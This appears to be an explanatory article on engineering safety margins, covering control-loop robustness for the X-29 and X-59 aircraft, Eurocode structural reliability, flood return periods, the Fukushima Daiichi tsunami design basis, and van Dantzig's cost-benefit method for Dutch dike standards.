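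| Bandwidth, relative to the original | Peak sensitivity | Gain margin | Phase margin | Phase margin guaranteed by the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.34 | 14.1 dB | 61° | 44° |
| 75% | 1.58 | 10.4 dB | 53° | 37° |
| 100% | 1.92 | 7.8 dB | 44° | 30° |
| 125% | 2.43 | 5.7 dB | 35° | 24° |
| 150% | 3.29 | 4.0 dB | 26° | 18° |

Higher bandwidth cut slow disturbances by a further 5 to 10 dB, but made disturbances between about 1 and 2 radians per second noticeably worse. A satellite with strong disturbances in that range may point more accurately with a lower-bandwidth controller, even when a higher-bandwidth one would still have acceptable margins.

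A controller for an unstable system must amplify disturbances more than it suppresses them. A growth rate of 6 per second, the X-29's worst, adds 6π, or about 19, to the total. That is equivalent to doubling every disturbance across a band 27 radians per second wide, even if the controller suppresses nothing.

Nearly all of this amplification has to fit below the frequency up to which the loop behaves as designed, which Stein calls the available bandwidth. In theory, a designer could make the amplification negligible by spreading it over an infinite range of frequencies. Stein argues that real hardware cannot respond precisely enough at high frequencies to do this, because structures bend, actuators lag and computers sample at intervals.

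### Stein's estimate for the X-29

To estimate the lowest possible peak, Stein assumed a simple shape for the sensitivity. It rises in proportion to frequency until it reaches its peak, M, at Ω₁, the upper end of the range in which the controller performs well. It stays at M up to the available bandwidth, Ωₐ, and equals 1 beyond that. The flat top keeps the peak as low as possible for a given total.

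The integral then has three parts:

- From 0 to Ω₁, the integral of ln(Mω/Ω₁) is Ω₁(ln M − 1).
- From Ω₁ to Ωₐ, the sensitivity is constant, which gives (Ωₐ − Ω₁) ln M.
- Above Ωₐ, ln 1 is zero, so nothing is added.

For a single unstable growth rate p, the sum must equal πp. The terms in Ω₁ ln M cancel, leaving Ωₐ ln M − Ω₁ = πp, and therefore

M = exp[(πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ]

For the X-29, Stein used p = 6, Ω₁ = 3 and Ωₐ = 40 radians per second:

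M = exp[(18.85 + 3)/40] = exp(0.546) ≈ 1.73

A peak of 1.73 guarantees a gain margin of 7.5 dB, which is enough, but a phase margin of only about 34 degrees. Relaxing the performance target would hardly have helped, because instability accounts for 18.85 of the 21.85 in the numerator. Even with Ω₁ at zero, the guaranteed phase margin would have been only 36 degrees. Guaranteeing 45 degrees with the original target would have required an available bandwidth of 82 radians per second, about twice what the aircraft had, or a growth rate of about 2.4 instead of 6.

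The actual phase margin can exceed the guaranteed minimum of 34 degrees, so that minimum alone does not rule out 45. But Stein worked out a realistic loop with nearly the same shape and found a phase margin of 35 degrees. The loop's response closely matched flight measurements from the aircraft. Several design teams had already failed to find an acceptable controller. The underlying limit was not apparent from their optimisation software, and they had argued heatedly about what one team or another was doing wrong. Stein thought a short calculation at the start would have settled the matter.

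Delay also limits how fast an instability a controller can handle. According to rules of thumb in *Limitations for SISO systems*, the controller's bandwidth must be more than twice the instability's growth rate, p, but a delay of θ seconds keeps it below about 1/θ. Both conditions can be met only if the delay is shorter than about 1/(2p). For the X-29, this limits the combined delay of the sensors, computers and actuators to about 0.08 seconds.

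### NASA's re-examination

The result depends heavily on the available bandwidth. With 20 radians per second instead of 40, Stein's formula gives the X-29 a peak of 2.98 and a guaranteed phase margin of 19 degrees. With 70 radians per second, the peak falls to 1.37 and the guaranteed margin rises to 43 degrees.

Stein attributed the figure of 40 to fuselage bending and computer sampling. Grauer, a NASA engineer, checked the agency's records and found the number about right but the explanation wrong. The structure began to bend significantly only at about 70 radians per second, and the computers sampled fast enough. The main limit was the actuators, which began to lag at about 20 radians per second. The control software partly compensated by responding to how fast the aircraft's motion was changing, a technique called lead compensation. In one version of the control system, this raised the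 effective bandwidth from about 16 to 40 radians per second.

Grauer's finding means that the available bandwidth depends partly on the controller, whereas Stein had treated it as fixed by the hardware. A designer who had taken the actuators' 20 radians per second as the available bandwidth before designing the controller would have concluded that the X-29 was much harder to control than it was.

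Grauer also examined six detailed models of the X-29, covering three flight conditions with both the main digital control system and the analogue backup. The last column below applies Stein's formula to each growth rate, with Ω₁ = 3 and Ωₐ = 40.

| Speed and control system | Growth rate, per second | Gain margins, down / up | Phase margin | Peak sensitivity | Peak from Stein's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
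| Mach 0.26, digital | 1.51 | 9.6 / 13.5 dB | 49.2° | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Mach 0.26, analogue | 1.52 | 6.6 / 20.1 dB | 45.6° | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Mach 0.70, digital | 2.86 | 8.6 / 8.1 dB | 45.0° | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Mach 0.70, analogue | 3.05 | 8.0 / 9.7 dB | 39.2° | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Mach 0.90, digital | 5.12 | 6.8 / 5.0 dB | 35.0° | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Mach 0.90, analogue | 5.18 | 4.3 / 6.4 dB | 35.4° | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Only the first three models meet both standard requirements. The third has a peak of 1.8, which by itself guarantees only 32 degrees of phase margin.

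Stein's formula underestimates the peak in every row. For the digital system at Mach 0.90, it gives a peak of 1.6, which would guarantee a phase margin of 36 degrees. That is close to the actual 35 only because two errors cancel out. The true peak of 2.7 guarantees a margin of 21 degrees, and the aircraft's margin was well above that minimum.

Grauer then considered the X-59, a research aircraft that Lockheed Martin built for NASA to fly faster than sound without a loud sonic boom. It is about half as unstable as the X-29, with a growth rate of up to 3.1 per second. But its long, slender structure starts to bend at about 33 radians per second, half the frequency for the X-29, which leaves less room for lead compensation.

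The analysis covered 203 flight conditions in the configuration that included the most unstable cases. Assuming an available bandwidth of 25 radians per second, as the hardware might suggest, made the aircraft look more robust than it was. At a growth rate of 3.1, that assumption gives peaks of 1.5 to 2.2, depending on the performance target, while the curves that Grauer fitted around the detailed results run from about 2.3 to 3.5. Peaks that high guarantee only small gain and phase margins. The margins Grauer calculated directly were acceptable, though some fell short of the traditional standard.

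Grauer concluded that Stein's method gives useful insight into the limits of a design but is too imprecise to set its margins. Engineers still need detailed models, direct margin calculations and simulations with random errors. The formula is most useful early in the design process, when it can show that a proposed aircraft will be hard to control.

### Flying with smaller margins

The X-59 mostly met the standard of 6 dB and 45 degrees at its preliminary design review, according to *X-59*, a presentation by the project's chief engineer at NASA (Brandon, 2024). The margins shrank as engineers refined their models of the structure, sensors, actuators and delays. Part of the early margin had existed only because the models were too simple.

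Restoring it would have meant giving up the quiet shape, which made the aircraft unstable and flexible, with a weak rudder and a tendency to roll strongly whenever it slipped sideways. The controller had to make strong corrections for the instability, but the flexibility limited how fast it could make them. Designers also had to keep the controller from exciting vibrations in the structure, and larger margins against those vibrations tended to reduce the margins for controlling the aircraft as a whole.

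NASA therefore asked what the standard margins were for. Brandon answered that they cover errors in the model and the effects of wear and maintenance. Grauer notes that military standards have to cover an aircraft's whole service life, so the X-59 team looked for requirements that suited a research aircraft and its mission. The team proposed a gain margin of 4.5 dB and a phase margin of 34 degrees, about three quarters of the usual values. With a 4.5 dB margin, the gain can be 68 per cent higher than expected before the control loop becomes unstable.

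The team also estimated the probability of instability directly. It ran simulations with random errors in the aerodynamics, weight, sensors, actuators and delays, and required a probability below 5 in 100,000. Ordinary random sampling would need about 200,000 runs to check a probability that small, so the team took extra samples from the extreme errors most likely to cause instability. The estimate depends on the assumed size of the errors, and the team set some of those sizes from experience.

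Brandon reports that the probability of instability did not correlate with the gain and phase margins. If this holds more widely, a design that meets the standard is not necessarily safer than one that does not, and checking the standard margins is a poor substitute for studying the errors directly.

The team also planned for engineers on the ground to measure the margins during flight, using small test movements of the control surfaces. Testing could continue only while the margins stayed above 3 dB and 22.5 degrees, half the usual standard. The X-59 has since made its first flight, and its test programme is still under way.

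The X-29 team had used similar checks. Pilots moved the stick back and forth at gradually changing speeds, and engineers calculated the loop's response from the radioed data. In the first months of testing, Gera found the measured gain and phase margins were within 1.5 dB and 3 degrees of the predictions. Errors that small would use up only part of the X-29's reduced margins, though the aircraft had not yet flown in its most critical conditions. When the team saw an unexpected difference, it did not move to new speeds and altitudes until it understood the cause.

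At first, this analysis took one to three days, so each flight could explore only one new condition. *Real-Time Flight Test Analysis and Display Techniques for the X-29A Aircraft* (Hicks and Petersen, 1988) describes how the team later compared measured and predicted margins during the flight. The two generally agreed closely, except at one condition, where engineers had to change the pitch controller's gain to restore adequate margins.

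NASA's *Launch Vehicle Flight Control Stability Margin Reduction Considerations* (2022) gives similar advice for rockets. It recommends margins of 6 dB and 30 degrees for controlling a rocket as a rigid body when the calculation uses expected values. When the calculation already includes variations in those values, 3 dB and 20 degrees are enough. A team that wants to use lower margins should study how sensitive the rocket is to further errors, simulate what an instability would do and compare other controller designs. Its case is stronger once the rocket has flown successfully and tests have confirmed the model.

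## How do designers allow for outside events?

Feedback margins mainly cover errors in the model of the machine. Designers must also allow for gusts, snow, floods and earthquakes whose severity nobody knows in advance. Most buildings have no controller to counteract these disturbances, so they must be built strong enough to withstand them. Structural engineers therefore treat both the load on a building and its strength as uncertain, and estimate how likely the load is to exceed the strength.

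### The reliability index

Let R be the resistance, the load a structure can carry, and S the load it actually meets. The structure fails if S is greater than R. If the two vary independently, the reliability index is

β = (mean of R − mean of S) / √(σ_R² + σ_S²)

where σ_R and σ_S are the standard deviations. (This β has nothing to do with the delayed neutron fraction, which shares the symbol.) If R and S also follow normal distributions, β gives the failure probability directly, as in these examples:

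| Mean resistance and load | Safety factor | Standard deviations | β | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 100 | 2 | 20 and 25 | 3.1 | 0.09% |
| 200 and 100 | 2 | 30 and 40 | 2.0 | 2.3% |
| 300 and 100 | 3 | 60 and 80 | 2.0 | 2.3% |
| 150 and 100 | 1.5 | 7.5 and 10 | 4.0 | 0.003% |

The first two structures in the table have the same safety factor, but the second is about 25 times as likely to fail. Raising the factor to 3 adds no safety if the uncertainty doubles. The structure with the smallest factor is the safest, because its load and strength hardly vary.

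The probabilities also depend on the shape of the distributions. For example, the distribution of the year's strongest wind has a longer upper tail than a normal distribution. If the load in the first row instead follows a Gumbel distribution, a common model for yearly maxima, with the same mean and standard deviation, the formula still gives a β of 3.1, but the failure probability rises from 0.09 per cent to about 0.56 per cent. Code writers therefore usually estimate the failure probability from realistic distributions and convert it into the equivalent β.

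### Partial factors

Few designers have the time or data to do this for every beam, so building codes reduce it to simple rules. Engineers once applied a single overall safety factor. Modern codes apply partial factors, which are separate factors for each kind of load and material. In the Eurocodes, the European standards for structural design, the basic rule for one permanent and one variable load is

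R_k / γ_M ≥ 1.35 G_k + 1.5 Q_k

G_k is the permanent load, such as the structure's own weight, and Q_k is a high value of the variable load. For wind and snow, Q_k has a 2 per cent chance of being exceeded in any year. R_k is a low value of the strength. For most materials, 95 per cent of samples exceed it. The material factor γ_M is 1.0 for structural steel, 1.3 for timber and 1.5 for concrete in compression.

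Suppose a roof member carries a permanent load of 100 kilonewtons and a snow load of 60. The factored load is 135 + 90 = 225 kilonewtons. A steel member needs a characteristic strength, R_k, of 225, and a timber one 293. Timber is also more variable, so its characteristic strength is about 71 per cent of its average, compared with 83 per cent for steel. The average timber member must therefore be able to carry about 413 kilonewtons, or 2.6 times the unfactored load, and the average steel member 271, or 1.7 times. The designer has given the more variable material a larger margin without calculating a probability.

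Code writers can work backwards from a target β to the factors, and JRC's *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (2024), a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes the underlying theory. For ordinary buildings, the Eurocodes recommend a β of 3.8 over 50 years, or about one failure in 14,000, with other targets for more or less serious consequences. Take the load from the first row of the table, with the same standard deviations. A β of 3.8 requires a mean resistance of

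100 + 3.8 × √(20² + 25²) ≈ 222

The most likely way for this structure to fail is for the load to rise, and the resistance to fall, to about the same value:

mean of S + β σ_S² / √(σ_R² + σ_S²) ≈ 174

The design value for both the load and the strength is 174. The load has a 2 per cent chance of exceeding 151, so its partial factor is 174/151, or 1.15. The strength has a 95 per cent chance of exceeding 189, so its factor is 189/174, or 1.08. Real factors also have to cover errors in the design calculations, and one set of factors has to serve many different structures.

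### Do Eurocode designs reach their target?

A single set of factors cannot give every structure the same reliability. Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, calculated β for 810 combinations of material, type of failure and load. The Eurocodes let each country choose among three rules for combining loads. The rule above gave a weighted average β of 3.74, close to the target. The other two rules, which allow some reductions, gave 3.51 and 3.48, which correspond to roughly three times the target failure probability.

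The variation between cases may matter more than the average, because the weakest cases contribute most to the overall failure rate. Under the first rule, individual values of β ran from 2.4 to 4.5, which correspond to failure probabilities of about 1 in 120 and 1 in 290,000. The average β, 3.74, corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 11,000. But if the values follow a bell curve with the standard deviation that Köhler and colleagues found, 0.46, the average failure probability is about 1 in 3,000.

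Much of this variation arises because the Eurocodes apply the same factor of 1.5 to wind, snow and the loads from people and furniture, although some of these are much less predictable than others. Köhler and colleagues calculated that the standard deviation would fall by nearly half, to 0.24, if the factors were 1.94 for wind, 2.35 for snow, 1.60 for people and furniture, and 1.19 for permanent loads.

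But some of the missing safety may already be in the maps designers use to estimate wind and snow loads. Formichi, Landi and Croce (2023), in *Calibration of partial factors for actions in the Eurocodes*, compared Germany's maps with weather records. On average, loads based on the records were only 71 per cent of the mapped value for snow and 83 per cent for wind pressure. Allowing for this raised the average β from 3.82 to between 3.90 and 3.98, and cut the ideal snow factor from 2.52 to between 1.80 and 1.96. Their starting β was already higher than that of Köhler and colleagues, partly because they used production data showing that reinforcing steel is usually stronger than its rating. Their later article, *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (2025), found similar caution in several countries' maps and warned that ignoring it would lead to needlessly heavy structures.

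Other studies also find acceptable averages with wide variation. Markova, Sousa and colleagues examined the choices of 20 countries in *Reliability of structural members designed with the Eurocodes NDPs*. They found reliability values from 2.9, for a composite floor slab in Latvia, to 6.8, for a masonry wall in the United Kingdom. Members carrying the most common loads met the target. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* (2025) reports that averages generally exceed the target, but a "non-negligible" share of designs miss it.

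All these figures come from models. Köhler and colleagues know of no reports of higher failure rates in the roughly 20 years since countries adopted the Eurocodes. That is reassuring, but failures are expected to be so rare that a threefold difference in failure rates between two rules could easily go unnoticed. A building is usually more reliable than its individual members, because when one fails, others can often carry its load.

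### Return periods

A load with a 2 per cent chance of being exceeded each year has a return period of 50 years, the average time between such events. The name suggests a regular schedule, but the chance is the same every year, even just after an event. If p is the yearly probability and the years are independent, the chance of at least one event in n years is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A 100-year flood has a 39 per cent chance of occurring within 50 years and a 63 per cent chance within 100. To keep the chance below 1 per cent over 50 years, a designer has to plan for roughly the 5,000-year flood.

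In the United States, the 100-year flood became a regulatory standard because it seemed a fair balance between protecting the public and avoiding overly strict regulation, according to the US Geological Survey's page *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*.

### Extrapolating from short records

Hydrologists estimate rare floods by fitting a curve to the highest flow or water level in each year. USGS's *Floods* gives ten years of data as the minimum and notes that longer records give more confidence. But even a 30-year record has a 74 per cent chance of containing no 100-year flood, so hydrologists have to extend the curve beyond the data.

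The standard curve for yearly maxima gives the level with a return period of T years as

x_T = μ + (σ/ξ) [(−ln(1 − 1/T))^(−ξ) − 1]

Here μ sets the typical yearly maximum, σ its spread and ξ the shape of the tail. As ξ approaches zero, the curve becomes the Gumbel distribution, which is thin-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls off exponentially. If ξ is positive, the distribution is heavy-tailed, and that probability falls much more slowly.

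The table compares a river whose floods follow a thin-tailed distribution (μ = 3 metres, σ = 0.5) with one whose floods follow a heavy-tailed distribution (ξ = 0.2). The second river's other parameters give it the same ordinary floods as the first.

| Return period | Thin-tailed river | Heavy-tailed river |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3.2 m | 3.2 m |
| 10 years | 4.1 m | 4.1 m |
| 30 years | 4.7 m | 4.9 m |
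| 100 years | 5.3 m | 5.9 m |
| 1,000 years | 6.5 m | 8.7 m |
| 10,000 years | 7.6 m | 13.2 m |

At the 30-year level the rivers differ by only 20 centimetres, so an engineer with a few decades of measurements could hardly tell them apart. Every extra 1.15 metres of wall makes an overflow about ten times rarer on the thin-tailed river, but on the heavy-tailed river, going from the 1,000-year to the 10,000-year level takes an extra 4.5 metres. If the engineer assumes the thin-tailed curve and builds a 6.5-metre wall for the 1,000-year flood, but the river is heavy-tailed, water will come over the wall about once in 170 years.

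Even with the right type of curve, a short record leaves a large margin of error. For the thin-tailed river, the 95 per cent margin of error on the 100-year level is about 0.7 metres either way with 30 years of data, and roughly 1.3 metres with ten.

These calculations also assume that the future will resemble the past. Suppose a changing climate raises every yearly maximum on the thin-tailed river by half a metre. A wall built for the 100-year flood then protects only against the 37-year flood. Dams and new buildings also change the odds of a flood. According to the US Geological Survey, urban development affects small floods more than large ones, because in a large flood the soil is saturated and rain runs off it as it would off pavement.

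### The tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi

The design basis is the set of outside events that a system must be able to survive. For a nuclear plant on the coast, it includes a tsunami of a stated height. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) revised this height several times for its Fukushima Daiichi plant in north-eastern Japan. The heights below are measured from a local reference sea level and come from the US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014).

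| Date | Basis | Tsunami height |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–1972 | The 1960 tsunami from Chile | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | New method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.7 m |
| 2008 | Trial calculation for a magnitude 8.2 earthquake nearby | 8.4–10.2 m, up to 15.7 m on land |
| 2008 | Trial calculation for a repeat of the tsunami of 869 | 8.7–9.2 m |
| 2009 | The 2002 method with newer data | 6.1 m |
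| 11 March 2011 | Actual tsunami | About 13 m, up to 15.5 m on land |

The Fukushima Daiichi site was originally a cliff about 30 metres high. TEPCO cut it down to 10 metres for the first four reactors, which brought the foundations closer to bedrock and made it easier to deliver equipment and pump seawater. In 2011, a tsunami flooded the area around those reactors to a depth of up to 5.5 metres, and three of them melted down.

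TEPCO had raised its seawater pumps after the 2002 and 2009 estimates, but did not strengthen the plant after the far higher trial results of 2008. Its staff later told the National Research Council that no magnitude 8 earthquake had been recorded off Fukushima, that neither the engineering society nor government agencies assumed one there, and that the source of the 869 tsunami was still uncertain. The company asked the society to review its method, which would have taken until about 2012. In Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*, a spokesman described the trial as a voluntary exercise that assumed severe conditions "without reasonable wave source models".

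The lack of a recorded large tsunami was weak evidence that the site was safe. By 2001, research suggested that very large tsunamis struck this coast every 800 to 1,100 years. With a return period of 1,000 years, even a complete 400-year record would contain no such event two times in three, yet a plant operating for 40 years would have a 4 per cent chance of being hit by one. TEPCO looked for tsunami deposits and found some north of the plant but none to the south. *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (Synolakis and Kânoğlu, 2015) reports a Japanese seismologist's explanation that the site showed no evidence of past damage because a high cliff had stood there.

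Official hazard maps divided the seabed into zones, each with its own largest expected earthquake, and did not include a rupture across several zones at once. The largest expected earthquake off Fukushima was about magnitude 8. The 2011 earthquake was magnitude 9, and an earthquake of that size releases about 30 times as much energy as a magnitude 8. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, some researchers had warned that magnitude 9 earthquakes could happen wherever one tectonic plate slides beneath another.

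Synolakis and Kânoğlu point out that nuclear standards require a safety factor of 1.5 for earthquake shaking, and ask why nobody applied a similar or larger one to flooding. A factor of 1.5 would not have been enough here, because it would have raised the 6.1-metre estimate only to 9.2 metres, still below the ground on which the reactors stood. The assumed earthquake was too small, and an ordinary safety factor could not make up for that.

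The Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake, had a wider design basis. In 1968 its planners estimated from two recent tsunamis that the highest wave would be about 3 metres. But they also considered the tsunamis of 869 and 1611, whose local heights they did not know, and put the plant at an elevation of 14.8 metres. The 2011 wave reached about 13 metres. The earthquake had lowered the ground by a metre, so the margin was only about 0.8 metres, but the main site stayed dry.

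People still disagree about whether TEPCO should have foreseen the danger. A parliamentary inquiry called the accident "manmade" in 2012, and in 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered former executives to pay 13 trillion yen. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) reports that a higher court reversed the order because the government's earthquake assessment had not given them a sufficient basis to act. But the court was ruling on the executives' personal liability. Engineers can have good reason to add protection even when the evidence is too weak to prove negligence, especially if the protection, such as moving a generator uphill, costs far less than a meltdown.

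A company can also choose its design basis dishonestly. Chubu Electric, which wanted to restart two reactors at its Hamaoka plant, told the regulator that it had generated simulated earthquakes in sets of 20 and picked the one closest to the average from each set. According to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), employees had picked the earthquake they wanted first, then chosen the other 19 to make it look average. An inquiry found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 assessments. The Japan News' *Japan’s Hamaoka Nuclear Plant May See New Screenings amid Data Fraud Scandal* (2026) reports that a whistleblower exposed the misconduct. Chubu Electric is withdrawing its application.

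### One event, several failures

Fukushima Daiichi had six outside power lines, 13 emergency diesel generators, and batteries. The earthquake cut off the outside power, and the generators started as planned. About 50 minutes later, the tsunami disabled 12 of the generators, along with batteries, pumps and electrical panels. Many of the generators were in basements. According to Synolakis and Kânoğlu, the fuel in the first reactor began to be damaged four to seven hours after the power failed.

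Engineers call this a common-cause failure: one event disables several protections that were supposed to back each other up. Suppose that each generator has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, two generators both fail once in 10,000 times and three fail once in a million. Now add a 1 in 1,000 chance that a flood disables them all. With c as the chance of the flood, p as the chance that one generator fails by itself and n as the number of generators, the probability of losing them all is

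c + (1 − c) pⁿ

| Generators | If failures are independent | With a shared flood risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 909 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |
| 13 | 1 in 10²⁶ | 1 in 1,000 |

Adding generators beyond the second in the same basement achieves almost nothing. Halving the flood risk would help far more than adding ten generators.

Designers also have to consider what caused the power cut when they estimate the flood risk. The chance of a tsunami arriving within an hour of a power cut is tiny on average, because most power cuts have nothing to do with earthquakes, but it is much higher when a huge offshore earthquake caused the cut. At Fukushima, the earthquake cut the outside power, and the tsunami it caused disabled the backup generators.

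Backups protect against a shared cause of failure only if they differ in how it affects them. The one generator that survived at Fukushima Daiichi was air-cooled and served the sixth reactor, where the ground was 3 metres higher. Staff used it to cool the fifth and sixth reactors, and both shut down safely. At the nearby Fukushima Daini plant, the tsunami knocked out nine of 12 generators, but one outside power line survived. Workers laid nearly 9 kilometres of temporary cable and brought all four reactors under control.

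The National Research Council lists changes that TEPCO could have made at Daiichi without rebuilding the harbour, such as sealing doorways, raising the generators and electrical equipment, and keeping spare equipment on higher ground. It cautions that flooding might still have disabled the plant, but these changes could have reduced the damage and given the operators more time to restore power.

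## How should the cost of losing control change the margin?

Most decisions about safety margins are harder than whether to raise Fukushima Daiichi's generators. Each further step of protection costs about as much as the last but removes less risk, so at some point the next step costs more than the harm it prevents. After the flood of February 1953 killed over 1,800 people in the Netherlands and broke the dikes in 67 places, the mathematician David van Dantzig worked out where that point lies for sea dikes.

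*Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (van Dantzig, 1956) explains that engineers had once built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record. The 1953 flood was far higher than any before it. Statistical work had found no practical upper limit to flood height, so every dike had some chance of being too low. The government therefore had to decide how much safety to pay for.

### The best height for a dike

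Suppose that a dike protects an area in which a flood would do damage D. The yearly chance of a flood is p₀, and raising the dike costs I per metre. Flood heights follow an exponential curve with scale b, so each extra b metres of height cuts the chance of a flood to 37 per cent of what it was. With a discount rate r, a loss of one euro every year has a present value of 1/r euros. The total cost of raising the dike by h metres and bearing the remaining risk is

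C(h) = I h + (D/r) p₀ e^(−h/b)

The total is lowest when the next centimetre costs exactly as much as it saves. Setting the derivative to zero gives

I = (D p₀ / (r b)) e^(−h/b)

and solving for the height gives

h = b ln(p₀D / (r b I))

At that height, the yearly chance of a flood is

p = r b I / D

The target probability does not depend on the starting probability, p₀. A low dike needs more work than a high one, but both should end up equally safe. The target also does not depend on any fixed cost of starting the work, although that cost can determine whether the work is worth doing at all.

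In one example, a flood would cause €10 billion of damage, and the current risk of one is 1 in 100 a year. Raising the dike costs €100 million per metre, each 0.3 metres of added height (b) divides the flood risk by about 2.7, and the discount rate is 4 per cent. The best choice is to raise the dike by 1.33 metres, which reduces the risk to about 1 in 8,300 a year. The work costs €133 million and cuts the present value of expected flood losses from €2.5 billion to €30 million.

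Building a dike too low is a worse mistake than building it too high. In this example, a dike 60 centimetres below the best height adds €132 million to the total cost, while one 60 centimetres above it adds €34 million. A designer who is unsure of the numbers should therefore favour a higher dike.

Van Dantzig knew several of the inputs only roughly, so he calculated the dike height using the least favourable plausible value of each. The result was 6.73 metres above the reference level. The existing average was 4.25 metres. He thought that combination of values was too pessimistic and settled on about 6 metres. According to his fitted curve, the sea would exceed that level about once in 200,000 years.

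According to Kind (2014), the official committee's cost-benefit analysis led to a standard of 1 in 10,000 a year for the central part of Holland. On van Dantzig's curve, that probability corresponds to a water level of about 5 metres. This level is not directly comparable with van Dantzig's height, because the standard set a water level that dikes had to withstand safely, whereas his height was the level at which a dike might break.

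### Ten times the damage

If the damage in the example rises tenfold, the best height increases by 0.3 × ln 10, or about 0.7 metres, which makes the dike only 50 per cent higher. The increase is this small because each extra 0.3 metres removes 63 per cent of the remaining risk, however high the dike already is.

That result depends on the exponential curve. Suppose instead that floods are heavy-tailed, and that the yearly chance of one exceeding a margin of m metres is c/m², where c is a constant. The total cost is then

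C(m) = I m + (D/r)(c/m²)

and the best margin is

m = (2cD / (r I))^(1/3)

Increasing the damage tenfold now multiplies the margin by the cube root of 10, or about 2.15. The table uses a value of c that makes both curves give the same margin at €10 billion of damage.

| Damage | Thin tail: margin | Thin tail: yearly risk | Heavy tail: margin | Heavy tail: yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10 billion | 1.33 m | 1 in 8,300 | 1.33 m | 1 in 3,800 |
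| €100 billion | 2.02 m | 1 in 83,000 | 2.86 m | 1 in 17,000 |
| €1,000 billion | 2.71 m | 1 in 830,000 | 6.16 m | 1 in 81,000 |

With the heavy tail, society pays for a much larger margin and still accepts more risk. An extra 30 centimetres removes a third of the risk at a margin of 1.33 metres, but only 9 per cent at 6.16 metres. So the more a failure would cost, the more the choice of margin depends on the shape of the tail, where data are scarcest.

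The Dutch measurements left some doubt about that shape. Van Dantzig's curve for Hook of Holland implies a b of about 0.33 metres and rests on records that began only in 1888. Ordinary floods fitted an exponential curve well, but the highest ones tended to be higher than it predicted. He suspected that a different type of storm caused them, and based his estimate on a group of storms that had followed similar paths. He pointed out that the calculation depends on the slope of the curve only near the height of the new dike, which the sea may never have reached.

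### Why the best probability falls over time

The simple formula treats the damage as constant. Van Dantzig allowed for growing wealth and for dikes that sink relative to the sea by perhaps 0.7 metres a century, but his solution returned each dike to the same flood probability at every renewal. Eijgenraam's *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* calls this "both incomplete and wrong". As the area behind a dike gets richer, a flood does more damage, so the best flood probability falls. CPB's *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* (2009) explains that, under some conditions, the best policy keeps the expected yearly loss within fixed bounds.

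If damage grows by 2 per cent a year, it doubles in 35 years. With a b of 0.3 metres, the dike then needs raising by 21 centimetres, plus whatever height it has lost by sinking.

*Risk-Aware Updating of Reliability Standards for Flood Defences* (den Heijer, van Gelder and Kok, 2025) adds growth, rising water and waves to van Dantzig's formula. For 73 stretches of Dutch dike, the results agreed well with the far more elaborate calculations behind the current standards. This supports using the formula as a shortcut, but the comparison is between two models that could share the same errors.

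Growth does not justify raising every dike. In 2008 a second government committee recommended standards at least ten times as strict, at an estimated cost of €11.5 billion. *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* supported stricter standards in only three critical regions.

### How the Netherlands sets its flood standards

Since 2017, Dutch law has set a maximum yearly flood probability for each stretch of major dike. ENW, the country's expert network on flood protection, describes the method in *Fundamentals of Flood Protection*. Analysts first find the economically best probability. They count each death as €6.7 million, use a discount rate of 5.5 per cent and assume that the economy grows by 1.9 per cent a year. They then apply a separate limit: nobody living behind a dike should have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood. The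 limit on the flood probability follows from

maximum flood probability = (1/100,000) / (chance of death for those who stay × share who stay)

The standard is based on the stricter of the two results. Two invented areas, both with b = 0.3 metres and no economic growth, show how either result can be the stricter one.

| | Small, deep polder | Large city |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
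| Damage apart from deaths | €200 million | €50 billion |
| Cost of raising the dike | €20 million per metre | €200 million per metre |
| Share who leave in time | 35% | 15% |
| Chance of death for those who stay | 10% | 1% |
| Best probability by cost-benefit | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 32,000 |
| Maximum from the individual limit | 1 in 6,500 | 1 in 850 |

The polder's standard comes from the individual limit, and the city's from cost-benefit analysis. In practice, the limit sets the standard for about a third of the dike stretches, especially those around deep polders that fill quickly.

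A third test concerns disasters that kill many people at once. ENW estimates that once all dikes meet the new standards, the chance of a flood killing 10,000 or more people will be about 1 in 100,000 a year. The government judged the national risk acceptable but tightened the standards for six stretches where a flood could kill unusually many people.

The inputs to Dutch flood standards change, and the law requires a review every 12 years. *Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2026), a letter sent to parliament in January 2026, proposed relaxing several standards. On the island of Schiermonnikoog, the permitted flood probability would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. New simulations had shown that floods there would be less deadly than analysts once thought, and the old calculations had assumed that few people could leave in time. The ministry now expects 65 per cent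 to leave. If they do, a standard of 1 in 100 meets the limit on individual risk as long as a flood kills no more than about 0.3 per cent of those who stay.

The minister argued that needlessly strict standards take money from dikes that need it more. The ministry's letter *Resultaten evaluatie Waterwet, subsidieregeling HWBP en herijking HWBP* (2025) had estimated that strengthening the dikes by 2050 would cost €14 billion to €23 billion, with only about €12 billion available. The islanders objected. In June 2026, the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat agreed that, before the change becomes law, it would work out evacuation and shelter plans for the islands and compare their cost with that of a stronger dike.

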